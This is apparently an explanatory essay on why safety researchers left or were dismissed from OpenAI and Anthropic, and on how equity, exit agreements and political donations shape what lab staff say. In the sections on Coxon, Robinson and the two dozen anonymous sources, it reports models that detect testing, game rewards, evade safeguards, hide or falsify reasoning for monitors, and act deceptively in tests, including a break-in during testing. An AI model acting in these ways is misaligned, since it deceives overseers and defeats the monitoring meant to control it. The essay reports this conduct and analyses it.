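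Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, a month after Daniel Kokotajlo. Sutskever left on polite terms, but Leike explained his reasons on X two days after resigning. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

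Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then posted a longer defence, arguing that the company had raised awareness of the risks and that nobody had a proven method for reaching advanced AI safely. Neither reply addressed the 20% promise directly. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups.

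Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. His complaint suited his new employer, which recruits on its reputation for safety, though he probably chose Anthropic because of the complaint. The move also limits what his resignation shows about his fears. He thought OpenAI was handling a dangerous technology badly, but he was still willing to work for another company that builds it.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

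For two years, most of the well-known resignations over risk were from OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), though he was referring to other crises as well as AI.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 got far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, but left both the company and the AI industry after four months. On X he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

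Coxon criticised both companies. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he wanted the companies to coordinate and thought a temporary pause in improving the models might be necessary.

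#### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within the day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

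Several news accounts misreported Hubinger's estimate. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* gives it as under 10%, the reverse of what he said, while Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports it correctly. Others treated his time frame and Coxon's as the same. Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk before the end of 2030 would be about 4%. Hubinger probably doesn't think it is spread evenly, because he worries about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems start improving themselves, which he said was happening faster than expected. In a follow-up post he called the risk from present models low.

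Coxon's sentence includes no probability. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% can "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone, so Hubinger's agreement with the sentence is little evidence of how many colleagues share his estimate. His "we" was not based on a survey either. Coxon's most testable claim, made to the Wall Street Journal, was that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

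Marks also backed Coxon in public. He said developers carry on despite the danger because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. This is an unusually direct admission from a current employee that money affects what the labs do. It does not show whether money also affects what their leaders say or believe about the danger.

#### Anthropic's reply and the marketing theory

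Anthropic at first declined to comment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A spokesperson later told reporters that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that it built models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Anthropic also said the world would benefit if the industry found a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models, and it did not contradict either man.

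The company expressed less concern than Hubinger in its official assessment, published in August. It said there was a low risk that its models would carry out AI research that led to a catastrophe, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Hubinger's two posts are consistent with the assessment, because it covered current models and his estimate covered future ones.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was shocked by the posts but suspected that some of the messaging was marketing before the share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI. The State of AI argues that this is unlikely because underwriters try to keep companies out of the news in the weeks before a listing, and none would want a client's own alignment lead to announce that the company has no plan for its most serious danger. This is a persuasive argument that Anthropic did not plan the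 messaging as marketing, but Hubinger could have helped its reputation with recruits whether or not anyone intended it.

The best evidence that Coxon was sincere is that he gave up his Anthropic shares. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests, meaning that it becomes theirs to keep. Coxon left two months before that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills. Had he stayed until early November, he would have owned shares less than two weeks before Anthropic closed its public offering. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably kept their vested stock.

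He still owns shares in OpenAI, so in principle he could gain if his warning hurt Anthropic and helped OpenAI, its main rival. But he accused both companies, and any law or slowdown that followed would hurt OpenAI too. Owning those shares also made it easier for him to give up his other shares.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. His fear about Anthropic was a forecast, and outsiders can make a similar one from public information. He did have inside knowledge of how the models behaved, and he said that models that recognise when someone is testing them were "just a daily fact" of the work.

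### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI around the end of September. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he had worked there for three and a half years, led the writing of the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too risky to release. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

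OpenAI's approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system, find out what goes wrong and strengthen the safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees occasional failures and that the failures grow as the models do. "The time for trial and error is over", he wrote. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slower planning and several layers of protection. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that he thought AI agents could, in an extreme case, escape human control and threaten humanity's survival, but he seems to have given no probability.

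Robinson traced OpenAI's approach to safety to the confidence of people who have always succeeded. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he described it as "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". An executive could hold this belief honestly, without thinking about shares. Feynman made a similar complaint about NASA, where managers took each flight that survived as a reason to trust the next.

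An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. OpenAI had held back a model on 28 September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive.

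The example only partly supports Pusateri. OpenAI's testing found a problem and its leaders accepted the cost, so the process worked as they intended. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any release, so withholding bad models from customers would not have prevented it. Robinson objected to learning about such behaviour by letting it happen.

Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he insisted the decision to speak out was his own. The firm may have helped shape how alarming the essay sounded, but hiring it is a weak reason to doubt his account, since anyone criticising a company of OpenAI's size in a national magazine could use professional help. Unlike Leike and Coxon, who worked on the models, Robinson mostly explained them to the public, so he is a better witness to how OpenAI decided what to disclose than to what its models might do.

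### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on monitoring its models. It accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Mediafax reports that the alleged recipients included an outside review group. According to Curi, the company believed they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe.

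The three stayed silent for a week, then released a letter to OpenAI's board. They said they had acted within their duties. Balesni wrote on X that he believed the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to NDTV's *Fired For Prioritising Safety*. The three feared that abrupt dismissals would frighten their former colleagues into silence, and that OpenAI might use the case to abandon its promise to host independent auditors permanently.

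The technical dispute concerned whether people will still be able to follow the written reasoning that models produce before they act.

A research executive at OpenAI told staff in a memo that he fully agreed with the three on that question and that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The excerpt OpenAI shared with the press did not discuss the alleged misconduct.

The two accounts could both be true if the researchers skipped a required approval when they sent outside reviewers material they thought the reviewers needed to judge a danger. They would then have broken OpenAI's rules for the sake of safety. The company has good reasons for such rules, since rivals and governments would like to steal its secrets, but the researchers also have a reason to suspect that it enforces them selectively. To settle the matter, someone independent would have to see what they sent, whether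 the reviewers had clearance to receive it, and how OpenAI treated earlier breaches by people who had not upset anyone at the company.

OpenAI's agreement with them on the technical question doesn't settle it either, because a manager can agree that a problem is important and still resent employees who take it outside the company.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals gave its other employees a reason not to talk to outside evaluators, since three people had lost their jobs after OpenAI accused them of sharing information with one. Unlike Leike, Coxon and Robinson, the three did not choose to leave, so their case is weaker evidence of how strongly they felt and better evidence of what OpenAI will tolerate.

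### Two dozen unnamed sources

Mills published the largest set of anonymous accounts on 24 November 2026, four days after Anthropic closed its share offering. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said the models were difficult and sometimes impossible to contain in internal tests.

Two technical problems worried them. Labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include evading safeguards. Researchers had relied on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models sometimes hid it or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

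Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Another debate was about using the strongest models only inside the companies, which would keep criminals from getting the models but leave the labs with a tool nobody else had. Researchers also complained that executives were out of touch and feared these executives would choose profit over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Mills's article includes no response from executives to the charge of putting profit first.

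Trask's headcounts imply that the two companies had about 15,000 employees between them. Two dozen sources would be at most about one in 600 of those, and some sources worked elsewhere. Mills may have spoken to everyone who would talk to her, or stopped when the accounts began to repeat. A source who claims that "many employees" share a fear is giving an impression of colleagues, who may mostly be friends or teammates.

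Other evidence supports their claims about the models, so these are stronger than their claims about their colleagues' opinions. According to Mediafax, Pachocki had acknowledged in September that people found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. He said this under his own name and had no obvious reason to make his company's product sound worse. The independent evaluators that the labs have promised to admit could check the rest of the claims about the models.

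The complaint that executives are out of touch is harder to test, and it appears to conflict with what Marks wrote in September, that more senior people are more concerned. If so, executives should be the most worried. Both claims could still be true. An executive might fear superintelligence in general more than a typical engineer does and yet know less about recent test failures. Or Marks may have had senior researchers in mind, while Mills's sources meant managers. The sources may also have judged executives by what they did, while Marks judged them by what they said in private.

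The report quickly became a political issue. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called for the public to hear from the employees directly. Testimony under oath would let lawmakers ask witnesses how they knew what they claimed, but the employees willing to testify would probably be fewer and braver than those who talked to Mills.

### Staff who would accept handing authority to AI

The next day, Mills (2026) reported an opposing view inside Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument, often made for self-driving cars, is that once a machine demonstrably makes better decisions than any person, refusing to let it decide leads to avoidable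 deaths. The article does not say how many employees hold this view.

Mills linked the view to Amodei. In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei had said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had imagined AI systems running research projects, directing people and distributing resources in the economy. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

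Anthropic's spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine oversight. Amodei replied on X the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He favoured automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug in many cases, but opposed letting AI govern people even if it would be more efficient (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

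Accounts differ on whether Amodei answered the reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he did not address his earlier remarks. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he cited his essays, including the 2024 one Mills had quoted against him, as evidence that he had always warned of AI tyranny. His distinction between tasks and governing fits most of the remarks Mills collected, since driving and research are tasks. It fits the economy run by AI systems less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. His denial concerned his own opinion, so the employees may still hold the view.

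Amodei had good reasons to reject the idea loudly. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price that week, and the governor of Maryland had just told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots. Amodei's critics also had motives, since Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, were competing with Anthropic when they came out for human control. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products".

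If the report is accurate, some of Anthropic's staff are less protective of human control than its chief executive claims to be, and technical staff don't always take the more cautious position. This doesn't mean they are careless about extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, where some people welcome it and others don't. Someone who expects people to lose control eventually may worry most about which system they lose it to.

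The disagreement also affects how people answer questions about risk. Two engineers might both expect a 10% chance that AI kills nearly everyone, a 40% chance that people permanently hand over authority and live well, and a 50% chance that people keep it. An engineer who counts every handover as a catastrophic loss of human control would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, while one who thinks a voluntary handover is fine would put it at 10%. Their survey answers would differ widely even though they disagree only about what is good.

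### What people say before and after leaving

The table compares what these people said before they left their labs with what they said afterwards.

| Who left | Earlier stated view | Stated view after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | A 10% to 90% chance of AI catastrophe | OpenAI puts products ahead of safety |
| Coxon, 2026 | Signed a request for tools to slow AI | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and neither lab acts responsibly |
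| Robinson, 2026 | Led OpenAI's safety reports | OpenAI is not nearly careful enough |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, 2026 | Warned in a 2025 paper that labs could lose the ability to read models' reasoning | OpenAI fired them for putting safety first |

Leike gave his risk estimate in 2023, while he worked at OpenAI. The upper end of his range was 90%, so he could hardly have become much more alarmed after he left, but he added criticism of the company. The three dismissed researchers had also stated their concern openly, in a 2025 paper they wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who shared that concern. They too added an accusation against their employer.

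Coxon's public statements became much more alarming on the day he resigned. People rarely change their minds that fast, so he had probably held back earlier, as the model of shaded statements predicts for someone who now has less to lose by speaking. But Hubinger and Marks said nearly the same about extinction and kept their jobs, though neither joined Coxon in accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. When Anthropic went public, Hubinger repeated that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. It seems that senior safety researchers at Anthropic, at least, could tell the public that AI might kill everyone without much penalty.

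If lab employees generally shade their opinion of their employer more than their opinion of the risk, the extinction estimates they give while still employed would be fairly reliable, but their silence about how well their company manages the danger would mean very little. This may not hold for an engineer on a sales product, whose manager would be less pleased by a post about extinction risk than the head of an alignment team would.

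Robinson probably changed his mind about the culture rather than thinking it broken all along, which would have given him less reason to stay for three and a half years. He worked through 12 releases, and the events he cited, starting with the break-in at Hugging Face, came in his last few months. Coxon also changed his mind, though apparently about whether moving to a more careful lab would help. He was worried enough about safety to switch labs in 2026, but four months at the more careful one convinced him that it would race too.

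If motivated reasoning had shaped these people's views, their alarm should keep growing for a year or two after they left. That will be hard to detect, because people who have become known for a warning gain a new stake in its being right and hear mostly from others who agree.

People who left for ordinary reasons would better test whether fear of the employer keeps most staff quiet. They are as free to speak as Coxon but have no grievance to justify. If fear were the reason for the silence, many of them should sound alarmed after leaving. Underwood, the former engineering leader at Anthropic, spoke to The Irish Times after he left and mostly agreed with how the company weighed safety against money. He is only one person, and reporters rarely interview others who left for ordinary reasons.

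## Pay, equity and political giving

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he lost shares that were two months from vesting. A colleague who had joined in 2023 would have had a much larger financial stake in the company's success. Most engineers at the labs own part of the company they work for, yet people who suspect executives of softening their warnings for financial reasons often treat engineers as disinterested.

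### What each group stands to gain

Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed "exercise price". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), which draws on the prospectus, reports that options granted in 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30. At the November 2026 offer price of $83, an employee with 100,000 of those options would have a gain of about $8.2 million before tax. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce that gain by $830,000.

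On 30 September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, including about $73 billion on options they could already exercise. The total comes to about $22 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but former staff hold some of the options, and early hires have much more than recent ones. Anthropic didn't disclose what individual employees hold, so outside firms have tried to model it. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have vested equity worth at least $1 million. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 non-founder employees would hold at least $100 million each. Reuters could not verify either estimate.

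High pay extends well beyond researchers. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for an assistant to manage executives' calendars and expenses, at a salary of up to $190,000. It told applicants that equity would be a major part of the pay.

Leaders own more, but the two groups overlap. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024, worth about $1.1 billion at the offer price. The founders hold between 240 million and 244 million shares each, and Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* notes that five of the seven own more than Dario Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. That would still leave each with about $4 billion.

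Some employees sold shares before the listing. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic offered in May 2025 to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, capped at $2 million a person. That October, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. Google and Meta pay their staff in shares of much larger companies, whose value depends less on any one AI model, but the most sought-after researchers can become very rich there too. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years, then doubled the offer when he declined.

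### How shares affect what one person says

Owning equity gives an engineer little reason to keep quiet. If she has options worth $8.2 million and posts that AI might kill everyone, and the post lowers Anthropic's value by one part in a million, she loses about $8. If a chief executive with $20 billion in shares makes a remark that lowers the price by 1%, he loses $200 million. The engineer's equity therefore adds almost nothing to c, the penalty for sounding alarmed in the earlier model, and her manager's reaction is a greater risk to her.

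A lab employee's shares can affect what she believes through motivated reasoning, whether or not her own words move the share price. Their value also depends on what her colleagues do together, since a lab could be ruined if hundreds of researchers left. And if the company has the power to take her shares away, she can lose everything she has vested because of what she says.

Giving the shares away doesn't necessarily remove the motive. Anthropic's longer-serving employees could pledge shares to charity and have the company add three for each one, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Someone who pledged $1 million of stock would direct $4 million to their chosen causes, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost those causes $400,000. TechCrunch, whose reporting UA.News summarises, estimated the employees' pledges at about $23 billion. It expected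 much of the money to go to groups working on AI safety or linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. The employees most worried about catastrophe may therefore have an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to be worth more.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take a departing employee's vested equity. This equity consisted of "profit participation units", which vested over several years and entitled employees to a share of the company's future profits. Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained the company's exit documents that month and described how they worked.

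OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign, in which they gave up legal claims against the company. Their termination letters told them to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. The release also required them never to criticise OpenAI and to keep that promise secret. If they refused to sign, the company's documents allowed it to cancel their units. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in its share sales, so people who kept their units might never have been able to sell them. One departing employee had seven days to sign. When they asked for more time to consult a lawyer, the company warned that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

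Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He told The New York Times that his vested units were worth about $1.7 million, and he said elsewhere that they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He expected to lose the units, and although OpenAI eventually let him keep them, that expectation is the better measure of how strongly he felt.

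Altman wrote on X on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision that allowed it and had not known about it. Four days later Piper published documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave the company power over vested units. Altman may have signed them without reading closely. Kwon, who later wrote OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, had signed termination papers containing the threat to cancel vested units. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where those promises were mutual.

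The silence of people who left OpenAI before that date is therefore almost worthless as evidence that they were content. Their release also allows a rare test of whether the threat to their equity kept them quiet, because it removed a large financial risk on a known day, when they had no particular reason to change their beliefs. Seven former OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter within two weeks. Most of the others still said nothing in public, so the threat cannot have been the only reason for their silence. Some presumably had no complaint, and some may have worried about their next employer.

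### The letter of November 2023

The letter that OpenAI's employees signed in defence of their chief executive drew a larger share of staff than any letter about catastrophic risk has drawn at a frontier lab. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI* (Catacora, 2023) recounts that over the following days more than 730 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men. The signers also told the directors to resign, and Altman was back within five days.

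When OpenAI dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' units that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Loyalty explains much of this. Many employees had joined to work with Altman, and the board had given them no example of what he had done wrong. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove him, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. Jan Leike, who would leave six months later complaining about OpenAI's priorities, publicly called on the board to resign. Emmett Shear, whom the board had hired to run the company, said the board had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. A researcher worried about AI risk could therefore have signed without thinking she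 was opposing caution.

Self-interest also explains a lot. If Altman and the leading researchers had left, the units would have been worth very little. Threatening to resign also carried fairly little risk, because Microsoft had offered everyone jobs at matching pay, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he would match the pay of any OpenAI researcher, according to Fortune (2023). Business Insider later reported that long-serving employees with the most money at stake drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late at night to ask for signatures.

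The pending sale can't explain every signature, however. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so around half of those who could sign had joined that year and had few or no vested units to sell. About 95% of the staff signed, so most of these newcomers must have signed too. They could still have hoped to make a lot of money later, and it is hard to refuse when nearly everyone on your team has signed.

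The letter also suggests that many of the staff didn't share the board's view of the company's purpose. The signers complained that the directors had said letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". That was a defensible description of the board's duties, since OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to put humanity ahead of the business. A commenter in *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a LessWrong discussion, compared the outrage to Americans hearing of the First Amendment and thinking it was extremism. Employees who had absorbed the charter could reasonably have thought the board was applying it badly, but the idea itself would not have shocked them.

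The letter makes it hard to treat OpenAI's staff as free of financial pressure, though it does not measure what they believed about catastrophic risk. In the one case where almost the whole staff acted together, they were protecting the value of their own units, and their interests matched those of the executives. Staff who dissent on a narrower issue such as SB 1047 stand to lose less.

### Brockman's money and his employees' objections

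OpenAI president Greg Brockman has put more of his own money into AI politics than any other lab executive. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). The group opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and has spent millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group a combined $50 million. In September 2025 the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting President Trump. Brockman's largest earlier political donation was $5,400.

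According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, Brockman described the gifts as personal and said he wanted to support the few politicians willing to defend AI while the public was wary of it. The gifts also suited his financial interests. Forbes puts his fortune at $25.5 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*. If most of that is OpenAI stock, a law that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost him as much as $255 million, about ten times what he gave to Leading the Future. The gift would make equal sense whether he cared only about his shares or believed everything he said about AI's benefits.

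Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and lost a congressional primary in June 2026. By February the donations were making some OpenAI employees uncomfortable. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's ties to the group, one of them told Transformer for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, from leaked Slack messages, that Kwon showed staff a draft of the company's answer on 1 June. OpenAI published the answer the same day, stating that no outside political group spoke for the company.

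Several researchers welcomed the post, but it didn't mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. The head of an affiliated nonprofit also told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders, though OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. The nonprofit's head may have meant Brockman, OpenAI's president, in which case he didn't see the donation as personal.

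Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, though he had pledged another $25 million for 2026. The message became public only when The New York Times reported it on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had warned managers that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic, according to the summary of leaked messages in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026).

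The employees clearly had some influence, because Brockman apologised to them and gave their distraction as a reason, but the timing suggests they weren't the whole cause. Leading the Future had said the second payment would arrive by the end of March, but it still had not come when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman might have been hesitating since the first complaints in the winter, or since the public campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions over his support for Trump. He also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He did not ask for the first $25 million back, and the group kept using it.

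### What companies and staff gave

In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic and the Brockmans were therefore backing opposite sides on regulation. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares, may not spend on politics, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

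Employees can give a candidate up to $3,500 directly for each election. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic staff had made 302 direct donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI staff had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to federal records analysed in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic's staff gave the most to Bores and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who was running for Congress.

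In the following three months, Anthropic staff gave about $1.6 million to candidates and committees, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*. Google staff gave about $608,000, OpenAI staff $296,000, Meta staff $245,000 and xAI staff $1,641. Those figures include gifts to both parties for any reason, and most Google and Meta employees don't work on AI. The table lists the gifts most clearly connected to AI regulation.

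| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Recipient's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | 2025 | Against strict rules |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 | For safeguards |
| Anthropic employees | Bores's campaign | $186,000 | To March 2026 | For safeguards |
| Anthropic employees | Wiener's campaign | Over $110,000 | To March 2026 | For safeguards |
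| Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic | DreamNYC, a super PAC | $500,000 | April to June 2026 | For Bores |
| OpenAI staff, in a single gift | DreamNYC | $200,000 | April to June 2026 | For Bores |
| A group of OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a rival to Leading the Future | Over $200,000 pledged | July 2026 | For safeguards |

The OpenAI gifts are better evidence of the donors' own views than the larger sums from Anthropic, because the OpenAI donors opposed their company's president. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's biggest donors had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's staff supported much the same causes as their executives, so their gifts could reflect fear of catastrophe, loyalty to the company, or hope that regulation would burden its rivals.

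Few people gave. Transformer's average of $12,500 per donor implies about 70 donors at Anthropic, or a little over 1% of its September workforce, and the three largest donors gave almost a third of the money. Many of OpenAI's largest donors worked on safety. These records, like the signatures on the SB 1047 letter, reflect the preferences of a committed minority.

The sums were also small for people this rich. A $3,500 donation is about 0.04% of an $8.2 million option gain, and $25 million is about 0.1% of Brockman's estimated fortune. Ziegler's $500,000 is harder to dismiss, because he signed the Right to Warn letter after leaving OpenAI and has backed the same cause with his own money while working for a lab.

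### Why scarce researchers can dissent

A researcher with rare skills risks less by criticising her employer because she can quickly find another job, and a rival will often compensate her for the unvested shares she loses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that speaking out gets her fired, and that being fired would cost her $200,000 in lost pay before she starts a new job. Her expected loss is $20,000. A customer support colleague with the same chance of being fired and $3 million in unvested shares to lose has an expected loss of $300,000, though his salary is much lower. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be wide for any plausible ones.

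The researcher is probably less likely to be fired, because her employer would lose her work to a competitor. OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving over Brockman's donations when they mentioned Anthropic. In 2023 they had made the threat much more bluntly by naming the company they would join.

Wealth can also make dissent easier. Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay at a lab, but those with enough savings can afford to leave or to disagree with their managers. Anthropic let employees other than founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and they may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that most of them must schedule any later sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. An adviser to Anthropic employees said the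 arrangement would make it easier for executives to share sensitive information with staff. If they do, unequal access to information would be less likely to cause disagreement between the two groups.

Researchers' leverage protects them more when they voice opinions than when they disclose information. OpenAI tolerated public criticism of Brockman's donations, but in October 2026 it dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni over their handling of sensitive information. All three had skills that other labs wanted, but OpenAI decided it didn't need to keep them. Employees who are easier to replace can expect less tolerance.

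### The amount of money or the duty to speak

People with similar stakes in a lab can take different public positions. Chris Olah owns slightly more of Anthropic than Amodei does. In 2024 Olah signed the employees' letter in favour of SB 1047, while Amodei, writing for the company, gave the bill only lukewarm support. Amodei may have liked the bill less, but because their stakes are nearly equal, his job explains his caution better than his shares do.

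OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved from asking for licences to calling government approval "disastrous", although he had no shares in the company to protect. He told senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when it restructured in October 2025. Forbes' estimates imply a fortune of around $3 billion from his investments elsewhere. OpenAI's success still brings him other rewards, such as power and fame, and a chief executive has to defend his company even if he owns no shares in it.

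Donations from Anthropic's employees show the effect of an official role more directly. About 69% of their personal giving in the spring of 2026 went to Democrats and 13% to Republicans. AnthroPAC, the company's political committee, also raises its money from employees, but it gave 55% to Republicans and 45% to Democrats. Company committees usually give to both parties because the company will have to deal with whoever wins. Party donations are weak evidence of how much anyone fears AI, but the same workforce's money was split differently when it was given in the company's name.

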